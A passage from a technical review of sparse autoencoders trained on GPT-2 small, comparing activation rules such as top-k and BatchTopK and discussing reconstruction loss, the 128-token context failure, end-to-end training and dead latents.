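| Gated | One computation selects the latents and another sets their strength | 5 L1 coefficients, 3 learning rates |
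| ProLU | Values below a learned threshold become zero and the rest stay unchanged | 6 L1 coefficients, 3 learning rates, 2 ways to approximate the threshold's gradient |
| Top-k | No penalty | k chosen directly |

The ReLU runs made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, about 51 billion in total and some 170 times as many as Bloom used. These baselines were therefore far better trained than the ReLU dictionaries people could download at the time. They also had few dead latents, no more than the top-k dictionaries, so dead latents can't be why they did worse.

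With 32,768 latents, top-k reconstructed the stream better than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about as well as Gated. At an L0 of 128, its lead over ReLU grew with the number of latents. With 131,072 latents, top-k gave the best trade-off between L0 and loss increase of all the rules. At an L0 of 128, it also had a smaller loss increase than the others at the same reconstruction error. Simple n-gram explanations fitted top-k latents better overall than ReLU latents.

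Only top-k can be set to an exact L0, so the curves for the other rules at L0 = 128 are interpolated between runs. One of the two ProLU variants never got above an L0 of 25, so its results don't cover less sparse dictionaries. The researchers were also comparing their own method with other people's, though the wide range of settings makes it less likely that they tuned the baselines badly.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, independently compared the released dictionaries. They chose 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small gave correctly, replaced the stream vector at the city's name with each dictionary's reconstruction of it, and reran the prompts. At layer 1, the model still gave the right answer 95% of the time with OpenAI's dictionary. With Bloom's, the figure was 56% on one set of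 prompts and 47% on the other. At layer 5, the figures for the two sets were 88% and 90% with OpenAI's dictionary, and 77% and 86% with Bloom's.

If k is 32, part of the difference at layer 1 comes from the number of active latents, because Bloom's dictionaries have fewer than 20 per token there. At layer 5 Bloom's have between 44 and 50, so OpenAI's dictionary did better with fewer. OpenAI's dictionary is also wider and uses normalised inputs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the top-k rule. Chaudhary and Geiger then edited selected latents to try to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. On this harder test, OpenAI's dictionary did about as well as the raw coordinates of the stream. On the first set of prompts, it scored 73 against their 71 at layer 1 and 70 against their 73 at layer 5.

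### Probe loss

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has a latent for any particular property. Gao and colleagues test for such latents with the 61 classification tasks from the first section, which include identifying the sentiment of product reviews, the language of a sentence, a person's occupation, the topic of a news story, and phrases such as "social security". A probe on a latent with value z predicts a "yes" with probability σ(wz + c), where w is a weight, c is an offset, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The probe loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, using the latent for which this average is lowest.

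For example, if a latent is 3 whenever the answer is yes and 0 whenever it is no, a probe with w = 2 and c = −3 gives the right answer a probability of 95% in both cases, for a loss of about 0.05. A probe that always assigns 50% has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

At a given L0, the top-k dictionaries generally had lower probe losses than the ReLU ones. Adding latents also generally lowered the loss, though it gives the test more candidates. As k increased, the loss fell and then rose. By k = 512, two-thirds of the stream's 768 dimensions, many latents were dense and the results were worse.

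The probes use each latent's value before the top-k step, so a latent can pass the test on text where it never makes the top k and adds nothing to the reconstruction. The probe loss therefore mainly tests the encoder's directions. Gao and colleagues also call the metric quite noisy, so small differences between dictionaries don't mean much.

### Changing k after training

A user might want more or fewer active latents than the number, k, that a dictionary was trained with, so Gao and colleagues changed k in finished dictionaries. Lowering it worked well. The largest latents alone gave a reasonable approximation, and each additional one improved it. Raising k slightly above its training value continued to reduce the error, but raising it further made the error substantially worse. Next-token prediction was harmed less.

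"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes this as overfitting to k. A likely reason is that training never penalises a wrong value on a latent outside the top k. For example, when k is 2, the fourth-largest value on a token has no effect on the main loss, so it can be positive even if that latent is irrelevant to the token.

Training on two values of k at once fixes the problem. When Gao and colleagues added one-eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k, the error no longer got worse at larger values, though reconstruction at k itself was slightly worse. For ReLU dictionaries, training with a weak penalty and keeping only the largest latents was sometimes more efficient than training with a stronger penalty, which agrees with what the commenter on Bloom's post had found on a circuit task.

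### A different number of latents for each token

Top-k uses the same number of active latents for every token, simple or complicated. In the table at the start of this section, token A has one large value and token B has three, but each gets two active latents. Gao and colleagues think this is probably suboptimal and would prefer to fix only the average number of active latents per token.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) do this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For a batch of n tokens, their rule keeps the n × k largest values in the whole batch. If the batch is tokens A and B and k = 2, it keeps 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9. Token A gets one active latent and token B gets three, so the average is still two per token.

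The latents kept on a token now depend on the other tokens in the batch, which would be awkward for a user examining one sentence. After training, the researchers therefore replace the batch rule with a single threshold. They find the smallest value the rule kept in each batch and average it over many batches. For this one batch, the threshold would be 1.9.

Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of four widths, from 3,072 to 24,576 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 1 billion tokens for each. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK mostly gave a lower reconstruction error and a smaller loss increase than top-k. With 12,288 latents, it also did better than top-k at L0s of 16 and 64. It beat JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises L0 instead of the sum of activations, at all three L0s. The results were less clear on Gemma 2 2B, a larger Google model, where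 JumpReLU had the smaller loss increase at L0s of 32 and 64. The researchers didn't test whether BatchTopK's latents are as easy to interpret as top-k's.

The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with the fewest active latents were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. Each text has only one marker, so in a text of 128 tokens, using one latent instead of 32 on the marker frees only about a quarter of a latent for each remaining token. Most of the benefit must therefore come from differences among ordinary tokens.

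A dictionary also has to be trained with a variable number of active latents. Gao and colleagues replaced the top-k step in trained dictionaries with a fixed threshold, and reconstruction was no better at an L0 below the training k and worse above it.

Both approaches are still in use. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses a modified top-k rule for 256 dictionaries, which cover every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and have widths similar to OpenAI's. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its dictionaries and applies a fixed threshold after training.

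According to *Priors in Time* (2025), top-k assumes that every token has the same number of active latents, while BatchTopK lets the number vary but assumes that each token's number is drawn independently from the same distribution, regardless of its position in the text. GPT-2's residual stream may not fit BatchTopK's assumption. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and suspect that this is because more features are present there.

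## How much of GPT-2's behaviour survives reconstruction?

Bloom measured GPT-2 small's loss with each of his twelve dictionaries in place, one at a time. The table gives his results from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, with the loss converted to perplexity (e raised to the loss). A model with a perplexity of 27 is on average as uncertain as if choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

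| Layer (resid_pre) | Variance explained | Loss with reconstruction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 3.32 | 27.7 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 3.33 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 3.37 | 29.1 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 3.48 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 3.44 | 31.2 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 3.45 | 31.5 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 3.44 | 31.2 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 3.45 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 3.45 | 31.5 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 3.45 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 3.52 | 33.8 |
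| 11 | 93.30% | 3.57 | 35.5 |
| Unaltered model | – | 3.3 | 27.1 |

Perplexity rises by 16% at layer 8, from 27.1 to 31.5, and by 31% at layer 11. Both percentages depend on the original loss, which is rounded. The unrounded loss could be as low as 3.25, and it is probably no higher than 3.32, the loss with layer 0 reconstructed, since a reconstruction is unlikely to improve the model. The loss increase at layer 8 is therefore probably between 0.13 and 0.20.

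Bloom also said that he took the losses from a very small batch at the end of training, so they are noisy. This noise may be why the loss at layer 3 is higher than at any of the next six layers.

Variance explained is a poor guide to these losses. Between layers 4 and 9 it drops by almost four points while the loss hardly changes. From layer 10 to layer 11 it improves by two points, but the loss gets worse. A good reconstruction score also doesn't show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, found that in many settings reconstruction metrics were similar for dictionaries of trained Pythia models, an open family of language models, and dictionaries of versions with random weights.

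### Is a loss increase of 0.15 large?

Almost any residual-stream dictionary gets a high "loss recovered" score, because the score counts the loss with the stream set to zero as 0%. Zeroing the stream removes the token embedding and everything the earlier blocks computed, whereas zeroing one MLP's output removes only one of the stream's many terms. This leaves the later blocks with no information about the text. At layer 8, the loss with a zeroed stream is 11.28, which is worse than the ln 50,257 ≈ 10.82 that a model would get by giving all 50,257 tokens the same probability. A dictionary could raise the loss by 1.0, which would multiply the perplexity by 2.7, and still score 87%.

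Gao and colleagues suggest measuring how much pretraining compute a language model would need to match the loss of the original model when it runs on the reconstruction. This requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Suppose that the full model has a loss of 3.0, one trained with half the compute has 3.1, and one trained with a quarter has 3.2. A dictionary that raises the full model's loss to 3.2 then preserves 25% of its compute. If zeroing the stream gives a loss of 11, the dictionary's loss recovered is 97.5%.

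In their paper's real example, GPT-4 running on the reconstruction from OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary recovers 98.2% of its loss by the older score, but it performs only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

GPT-2 small is the smallest model in its family, so its loss after reconstruction can't be compared with that of a smaller GPT-2. A commenter on Bloom's post used Pythia instead, and estimated that an increase of 0.3 in loss is about the difference between the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. Another commenter guessed that something similar holds for GPT-2, but pointed out that the two families use different tokenizers and that the losses came from different texts. Bloom accepted the criticism and said he should have called his reconstructions "pretty good" only in comparison with his earlier ones.

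They also disagreed about whether the loss increase matters. The commenter who raised the objection argued that a dictionary that can't match the model across all kinds of text probably hasn't found the variables the model computes with. Good results on a narrow task wouldn't reassure this commenter, because almost any method can fit a small enough set of inputs. On a single token, for instance, you could call the entire activation vector a "feature" and reconstruct it perfectly, but that explanation would be useless for the next prompt.

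Others replied that people can explain a narrow task, or monitor a model for one kind of behaviour, without a dictionary that is competitive everywhere. Some explanations of narrow tasks carry over to new examples, and a large model may consist of many separate rules of thumb. Neither side had an experiment that could settle this. The objection seems right for anyone who wants a complete account of GPT-2, but a user interested in one task can measure performance on that task.

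An average can also hide large differences between examples. In a similar experiment on one layer of GPT-2 small, another commenter found that the loss stayed about the same on most examples but rose sharply on a long tail of others. A small test with an attention head suggests how this can happen. The head attended to "Mary" in a prompt that also contained "John", and it still did so when the tester kept only the three strongest latents. When "Martha" replaced "John", the tester had to keep more latents to get the same result. A reconstruction may therefore keep enough detail to distinguish dissimilar names but not similar ones.

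Loss increase is a proxy for how useful an SAE is. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) say in *SAEBench* that most earlier work on SAEs relied on such proxies, whose practical relevance is unclear. They offer a suite of eight metrics instead.

### The 128-token limit

Soon after the release, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, tested the dictionaries for layers 1 and 7 with his own code. His L0 and sum of activations agreed with Bloom's, but his losses with the reconstructions were far higher. He thought it equally likely that the bug was in his code or in Bloom's. The two of them went through several explanations in the comments on Bloom's post:

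- **Padding.** Marks suspected that Bloom had counted the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length. These are easy to predict and would have lowered the average loss. Bloom's data contained hardly any.
- **A noisy batch.** Bloom recomputed the loss for some of the dictionaries on more text, and it was still low.
- **The wrong vectors.** Bloom wondered whether Marks had taken the stream from the wrong end of the block. Marks had already checked that his activations were the same as those from TransformerLens.
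- **The dataset.** Marks switched to OpenWebText, on which Bloom had trained. His reconstruction errors improved, but the loss at layer 1 was still very bad.
- **The decoder bias.** Bloom ran Marks's own dictionaries through his code, got poor results from one of them, and thought that Marks didn't subtract b in the encoder. Marks's code did subtract it, and Bloom's correction turned out to help only some of the dictionaries.

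Logan Riggs, whose results were close to Bloom's, found why Marks's differed. Bloom had evaluated his dictionaries on 128-token passages, the length used in training, while Marks had used passages of any length. Reconstructions got much worse after the 128th token. When Marks restricted his test to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's results.

The likely explanation involves the position embedding. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, but a dictionary trained on 128-token passages is trained on only the first 128. At position 500, the stream contains a component that no latent was trained to reconstruct, and this component may also activate latents that represent something else.

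Marks's own dictionaries, for a small Pythia model, kept working on long passages even though he had trained them on at most 128 tokens. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. But Marks had also trained on passages of varying length, padding the shorter ones on the left, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. One commenter expected either change alone to be enough.

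In late February 2024, Evan Anders and Bloom ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Beyond position 128, the number of active latents, the reconstruction error and the loss increase all rose sharply, most of all at layers 1 to 4. In the last layers, the rise began later, at about position 200. Braun and colleagues list this failure among the known problems with SAEs and credit Anders and Bloom's follow-up.

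Anders doubted that the position embedding could explain all of this. At layer 0 the stream is the sum of the token and position embeddings, so position is the obvious explanation there. After the first block, however, the stream's norm is about ten times as large, and the original position vector is only a small part of it. He and Bloom didn't test the explanation directly. A commenter suggested testing it by leaving the position vector out of the reconstruction and adding it back by hand.

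Anders and Bloom also tested GPT-2 on two reading benchmarks, replacing one layer at a time with its reconstruction. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a short passage, and the unaltered model got 26.6% of 1,000 questions right. Replacing an early layer lowered the score little, but replacing a later one lowered it appreciably. In the Children's Book Test, the model must fill in a missing word after reading 20 sentences of context, so the prompts are well over 128 tokens long. The unaltered model scored 41.9% on 1,000 of these questions. It got almost nothing right with an early layer replaced, but kept about two-thirds of its original accuracy with a later layer replaced.

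Anyone who uses Bloom's dictionaries should cut texts into passages of at most 128 tokens or discard the latents for later tokens. The same applies to OpenAI's dictionaries, with a limit of 64 tokens. The Apollo Research dictionaries are a better choice for long texts because their training covered GPT-2's full context.

### Layer and position in OpenAI's dictionaries

OpenAI's results confirm that reconstruction error and damage to predictions can move in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues found that normalised error was lowest at the early layers, rose with depth, and then fell at the last two positions, while the increase in loss kept growing through the last position. The first of those two positions, resid_post of block 10, is the same vector as Bloom's layer 11, where his table also shows better variance explained but a higher loss. Because the two suites used different activation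 rules and training settings, the pattern probably comes from GPT-2 rather than from how either group trained its autoencoders.

Gao and colleagues don't explain why the damage keeps growing. One plausible reason is that the stream near the end of the model is almost a prediction. After the last block, the model only normalises the vector and compares it with a direction for each token in the vocabulary. An error along one of those directions therefore changes the prediction directly, even when it is a small share of the total variance.

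They found that later tokens in a passage are harder to reconstruct even within the range of positions used for training, so this effect is separate from the failure of Bloom's dictionaries after token 128.

The first token has a much lower normalised reconstruction error than any other position, but replacing it with its reconstruction does more harm than replacing other tokens. Gao and colleagues link this to the first token's vector being extremely long at most layers. Earlier research had found that attention heads attend to such vectors when no other token has useful information. On this account, the vector's large component does little for the prediction at the first token, but attention at later tokens depends on it.

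The mismatch between error and damage largely disappears in the earliest layers and at the final one, where the first token's vector has a more normal length, which is consistent with the explanation. The simplest precaution is to leave that vector unchanged when inserting a reconstruction, and to say so when reporting the loss.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

If the dictionary's errors were just noise, replacing the original vector with its reconstruction should do about as much harm as replacing it with any other vector at the same distance from the original. Wes Gurnee tested this in March 2024, and Lee and Heimersheim later reran his work with different comparisons in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024).

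Gurnee measured the change in GPT-2's output mainly by KL divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

Here P(t) is the probability that the unaltered model gives to token t, and Q(t) is the probability after the replacement. KL divergence can reflect changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.4 and 0.1, and the replacement swaps the last two probabilities. The loss on this token doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.3 × ln 4 ≈ 0.42.

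Gurnee tested Bloom's dictionaries on about 2 million tokens, in 16,000 passages of 128 tokens each. For each vector x, he computed the distance from x to its reconstruction, then moved x the same distance in a random direction. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as these random replacements, and two to four times as large an increase in loss. For dictionaries trained on attention outputs, the ratio for KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7.

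He ruled out two simple causes. One was shrinkage, which makes reconstructions too short. When he rescaled the original vector to the reconstruction's length, the output hardly changed. The other was a build-up of similar errors over a whole passage. When he replaced only token 32, the reconstruction was still more than twice as harmful as the random vector at that token. The same was true at the next token, except at layer 11.

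The extra damage varied widely between reconstructions. At one position in layer 6, Gurnee compared each reconstruction with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as the random vectors, and many did far more. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at others. He found no obvious type of token that explained the large gaps, and rare tokens were no worse than common ones.

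Gurnee called the errors pathological, but he also gave a reason his comparison might be unfair. He imagined an activation space with 1,000 dimensions in which the real vectors use only 500 and the rest don't affect the model's output. Half of a random step's squared length would then lie in dimensions that have no effect. For small steps, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so the random step would increase it only about half as much as a step of the same length confined to the dimensions in use.

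Lee and Heimersheim took up this possibility in October 2024. They needed steps in realistic directions, and tried two ways of making them:

- **Real mixture:** take the difference between the activations on two other tokens.
- **Covariance-matched mixture:** draw two random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and take their difference.

In both cases they then scaled the step to the required length. They avoided moving x towards another activation, as Heimersheim had done in earlier work with Jake Mendel. That step is the other vector minus x, so it partly erases x. Lee and Heimersheim found that such steps changed the output more than the mixtures did, and inferred that subtracting x was inflating the effect.

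They repeated Gurnee's test and again found that reconstructions did much more harm than steps in completely random directions. But the realistic steps did about as much harm as the reconstructions. At layer 6, where they tested dictionaries with different L0 values, the match with the covariance-matched mixture was close. At other layers the match varied considerably, and they did not explain why.

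This largely answers the charge that SAEs make unusually harmful errors, since most of Gurnee's gap seems to come from a baseline that disturbed the model too little. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found GPT-2 more sensitive to movement towards real activations than to movement in random directions. But the reply doesn't change the loss increases in Bloom's table. It also compares averages, which could match even if the reconstructions fail badly on a few tokens while the realistic steps do moderate harm on every token.

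*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the reconstruction error vector, so the dictionaries studied there were missing something systematic.

### Replacing several layers

Every loss in Bloom's table comes from replacing only one layer. A full account of GPT-2 in terms of latents would need dictionaries at many layers at once, and the commenter who cited Pythia worried that their errors would add up, or worse. If Bloom's twelve loss increases added up, the total would be about 1.67, which would multiply the perplexity by more than five. The real total could be lower if the dictionaries all discard the same information, because the later ones would then remove little more. It could also be higher, since each dictionary after the first would receive vectors unlike those it was trained on.

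Bloom hadn't tried this, although he had once or twice seen errors from an early layer spread to later ones. Anders and Bloom examined the spread more closely by replacing one layer, letting the model continue, and passing the resulting vectors at each later layer through that layer's dictionary. They used only the first 100 tokens to avoid the context problem.

Most replacements made the later dictionaries less accurate and made them use more latents. The layer 9 dictionary did badly whichever earlier layer was replaced, and the layer 3 dictionary did especially poorly after a replacement at layer 2. The researchers suspected that layer 9 depends on something that the earlier dictionaries all fail to capture, but didn't identify it. They also didn't insert the second reconstruction into the model, so their test doesn't measure the loss with two dictionaries together.

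### Training on the model's output

Because reconstruction error is an imperfect guide to how much a dictionary damages the model's behaviour, Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries to reduce that damage directly. They compared three training methods on GPT-2 small, all of which keep the L1 penalty on the latents.

- **Local** training is the standard method, which minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² at the dictionary's own layer.
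- **End-to-end** training puts x̂ into the model, runs the remaining blocks, and minimises the KL divergence between the new output and the original one. It doesn't ask x̂ to resemble x.
- **End-to-end training with downstream reconstruction** also minimises the squared error at all later layers, though not at the dictionary's own.

They added the last version because a dictionary trained end to end could lead the model to the right prediction by a different route from the usual one. The vector it sends might, for example, work through part of a later block that GPT-2 normally uses for another purpose. The output would match, but we would learn little from the latents about how GPT-2 normally produces it. Matching the later layers makes this harder to do.

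The table compares dictionaries chosen to have similar loss increases at each layer.

| Layer (resid_pre) | Training | L0 | Latents alive | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
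| 6 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | With downstream reconstruction | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

For the same increase in loss, both new methods need roughly half as many active latents as local training, or fewer, and they also use fewer latents over the whole dataset. At layer 6, with L0 between 50 and 300, they cause less than 45% of the loss increase that local dictionaries cause at the same L0. Local dictionaries therefore use many of their latents for variation that has little effect on the next token. Braun and colleagues found one such direction at layer 10, which the local dictionary reproduced faithfully but the dictionary trained with downstream reconstruction left out.

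Plain end-to-end dictionaries had much larger errors at every later layer than local dictionaries, so the model was reaching similar outputs by a different path. When Braun and colleagues trained two end-to-end dictionaries from different random starting weights, the two also learned quite different directions. With downstream reconstruction, the errors at later layers came close to those of local dictionaries, and two runs learned similar directions.

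End-to-end dictionaries took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as local ones, because each training step has to run the rest of GPT-2. Local dictionaries might not have caught up even with the same compute. Braun and colleagues tried giving them two-thirds more latents and, separately, twice as much data, and neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and loss.

Judging these dictionaries by loss increase is somewhat circular, since they are trained on something very close to it. Braun and colleagues defend this, arguing that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. Lee and Heimersheim provide a test that doesn't use the training objective. At layer 6, they pushed the residual stream along the decoder directions of latents that were alive but not active in the passage, and measured how much the output changed.

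Pushes along end-to-end directions did not have a larger effect than pushes along local ones, although they should have if end-to-end training finds the directions that matter most to GPT-2. Among three dictionaries with L0 values of about 30, pushes along the plain end-to-end dictionary's directions had the weakest effect. With downstream reconstruction added, short pushes still had less effect than local ones, but the difference shrank for longer pushes. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that plain end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through the space, which would make them more like random directions. They also warn that equal L0 may be an unfair basis for comparison, because end-to-end dictionaries preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

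Among the Apollo dictionaries, the version with downstream reconstruction is the best default. It preserves GPT-2's predictions with fewer latents and keeps later-layer activations close to their original values, although there is only weak evidence that its individual directions have a larger effect on the model's behaviour.

Later work has kept looking for ways to reduce the added loss with less compute. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, note that training dictionaries with gradients from the language model takes a lot of compute and still leaves a significant increase in loss. They keep a trained dictionary fixed and fine-tune the language model around it, using a small set of extra weights. This can lower the loss with the dictionary in place, but the latents then come from a slightly different model from the one people set out to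 explain.

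## How many latents never fire, or fire almost everywhere?

Bloom's twelve dictionaries have 294,912 latents in total, of which about 17,900 (6%) are dead. The dead count is calculated from the alive percentages in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*.

| Layer (resid_pre) | Alive | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 4,915 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 4,080 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 4,915 |
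| 3 | 86.3% | 3,367 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 565 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 74 |
| 6–11 | 100% | About 0 |

The first four layers hold 96% of the dead latents. Because of rounding, a layer listed as 100% alive could still have a dozen dead latents. Dead latents add nothing to a reconstruction, so the layer 0 dictionary works like one with 19,661 latents. Bloom stored each latent's firing frequency alongside the weights, so users can filter out the dead ones.

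### How long to wait before calling a latent dead

When Sam Marks checked layers 1 and 7, he found slightly fewer live latents than Bloom had. He suspected that his batch of 8,192 tokens was too small. Bloom agreed, because many latents fire on fewer than one token in 1,000. The table gives the chance that a live latent never fires in a sample, assuming it fires independently on each token. The sample sizes are those of Marks's batch, Bloom's dashboards, OpenAI's test for dead latents, and the wait before Bloom's ghost gradients started.

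| Latent fires on one token in | 8,192 tokens | 3.1 million | 10 million | 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 million | 99% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 73% | 37% | 13% |

Real latents are even easier to miss, because they fire in clusters. A latent for astronomy may fire many times in one article and never in the next thousand, and 8,192 tokens fill only 64 passages of 128 tokens. The error should also be larger at layer 1 than at layer 7, because Marks's batch contained only about five firings per latent at layer 1, where the L0 is 14.68, compared with about 19 at layer 7.

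OpenAI counts a latent as dead only if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, so most rare latents are not counted as dead. When Gao and colleagues trained about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small with the auxiliary loss, the matched initialisation or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. With the auxiliary loss, almost none were dead by the end. In their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, 7% of the latents, more than a million, were still dead.

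Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, avoids dead latents by reversing top-k, the rule under which each token keeps its k largest latents. Each latent instead keeps the tokens on which its value is highest, up to a quota. This forces every latent to fire every few batches, so the absence of dead latents isn't evidence that each latent represents something useful.

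### Why are the dead latents in the early layers?

One possible reason is that the early layers need fewer latents. An average token activates 12 latents at layer 0 and 71 at layer 9, so the average latent fires about once every 2,000 tokens at layer 0 and about once every 350 at layer 9. A commenter on Bloom's post thought the later layers might have few dead latents because they need more latents than they have, and suggested training autoencoders of several widths to find out.

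The bug in Bloom's ghost gradients explains why dead latents stayed dead, but it affected every layer, so it doesn't explain the differences between layers. Georg Lang suggested that the penalty is weaker in later layers, and he applied this explanation to firing frequencies as well as L0. It fails for both because Bloom's code almost certainly divided the error by the vector's length.

The Apollo Research dictionaries show the opposite pattern. Of the 46,080 latents in each locally trained dictionary, about 11% were dead at layer 2, 44% at layer 6 and 28% at layer 10. The layer 2 and layer 6 dictionaries have similar L0 values, at 73.5 and 69.4, while Bloom's layer 2 dictionary has an L0 of only 18.80. This suggests that Bloom's early dictionaries had so many dead latents because they activated so few at a time, rather than because the early residual stream contains too little to occupy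 24,576 latents. The evidence is limited because the two groups used different widths and context lengths, and Apollo tested for dead latents on only 500,000 tokens.

### Reading a histogram of firing frequency

Bloom plots a histogram of the base-10 logarithm of each latent's firing frequency, because a single percentage of live latents doesn't distinguish a latent that fires on every second token from one that fires once in a million. A latent at −3 fires on one token in 1,000, and a latent at −1 on one in ten. Zero has no logarithm, so the code adds a tiny constant to every frequency, and all the dead latents form a spike at the far left.

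Bloom reads the plot as follows:

- **Too sparse:** there is a large spike of dead latents, which means that the L1 penalty is too strong.
- **Too dense:** many latents lie to the right of −2, firing on more than one token in 100. A few are acceptable, such as one for tokens that begin with a space.
- **About right:** most latents lie between −5 or −4 and −3, with few in either of the other groups.

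A weaker sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents dead but encourages dense ones, and Bloom found it hard to avoid both problems before he changed his training method. He considers the histogram of latent firing frequencies one of the most important things to get right and more informative than L0 alone, though he notes that the ideal range varies with the model and the width.

The distribution of firing frequencies must also vary with the layer, because L0 is the sum of those frequencies and differs between layers. If each of the 24,576 latents fired on at most one token in 1,000, L0 could not exceed 24.6, and only layers 0 to 2 have an L0 below that. Layer 8 has an L0 of 65.47, so at least about 41 of the latents active on an average token must be ones that fire on more than one token in 1,000 (to the right of −3 on the histogram).

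*GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom's training report, describes a right-hand peak that grows with each layer. It compares this with earlier work at Anthropic, in which widening a dictionary made the peak near −4 grow and shift left. The report also says that "dense features" disappear after layer 5. "Dense" is almost certainly a slip for "dead", since the share of live latents reaches 100% at layer 6 and the report then recommends larger dictionaries for the later layers.

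Gao and colleagues counted how often each latent in OpenAI's autoencoders fired over 15 million tokens. Their histograms of log firing frequency have only one peak and roughly follow a bell curve. Adding latents at a fixed k shifts the curve toward lower frequencies. They also measured each latent's importance as its average squared activation over all tokens, including those where it doesn't fire. By this measure, a dense latent can be less important than a rare one. For example, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens with an activation of 0.5 scores 0.10, while one that fires on 1% with an activation of 5 scores 0.25.

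How many dense latents does a released OpenAI dictionary have? If k is 32, the frequencies add up to 32, so at most 320 latents can fire on more than one token in ten. A fit by Ayonrinde gives a more realistic figure. In OpenAI's open dictionaries, a latent's frequency depends on its rank r, counting from the densest, roughly as

frequency ∝ 1/(r + 6.8)

This is Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, about 31 latents would fire on more than one token in ten, and about 370 on more than one in 100. Those 370 are just over 1% of the dictionary but would account for nearly half of all firings. The fit is best between ranks 100 and 20,000, so the figure of 31 is an extrapolation. It may be somewhat high, because the formula gives a rate of 49% of tokens for the densest latent, while the densest that Gao and colleagues describe at layer 8 fires on about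 40%.

At the other end, latents beyond rank 20,000 fire less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is among the rarest 25% and fires less than 60% as often as predicted. On this account, a latent that fires rarely gets few training updates, becomes less useful and fires even less. However, the same formula predicts that even the rarest of 32,768 latents fires on one token in 8,600. If frequencies instead follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, many healthy latents will be rarer than that, and some "dying" latents may represent rare things.

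### The densest latents at layer 8

Gao and colleagues looked by hand at the densest latents in a variety of layer 8 dictionaries, which differed in width and training. The same four kept appearing:

| What the latent responds to | Tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|
| Later positions, more strongly as the text goes on | About 40% |
| Earlier positions, except the first | About 35% |
| The first position | About 30% |
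| Repetition, such as series of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves | About 20% |

Together, these latents fill an average of 1.25 of the k places per token. The two latents for later and earlier positions seem likely to fire even more often under a different activation function, because top-k probably sets their smaller values to zero.

In 64-token passages, the first position makes up 1.6% of tokens, so about 95% of the first-position latent's firings must be elsewhere. Its activation at the first token is large and nearly constant, at 14.6 to 14.8. Its other activations are mostly much smaller and follow no pattern that the researchers could recognise. They conjecture that these smaller values are just interference from other vectors that overlap slightly with the first-position direction. Similarly, the repetition latent activates most strongly on highly repetitive text, but a random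 activation usually has nothing to do with repetition.

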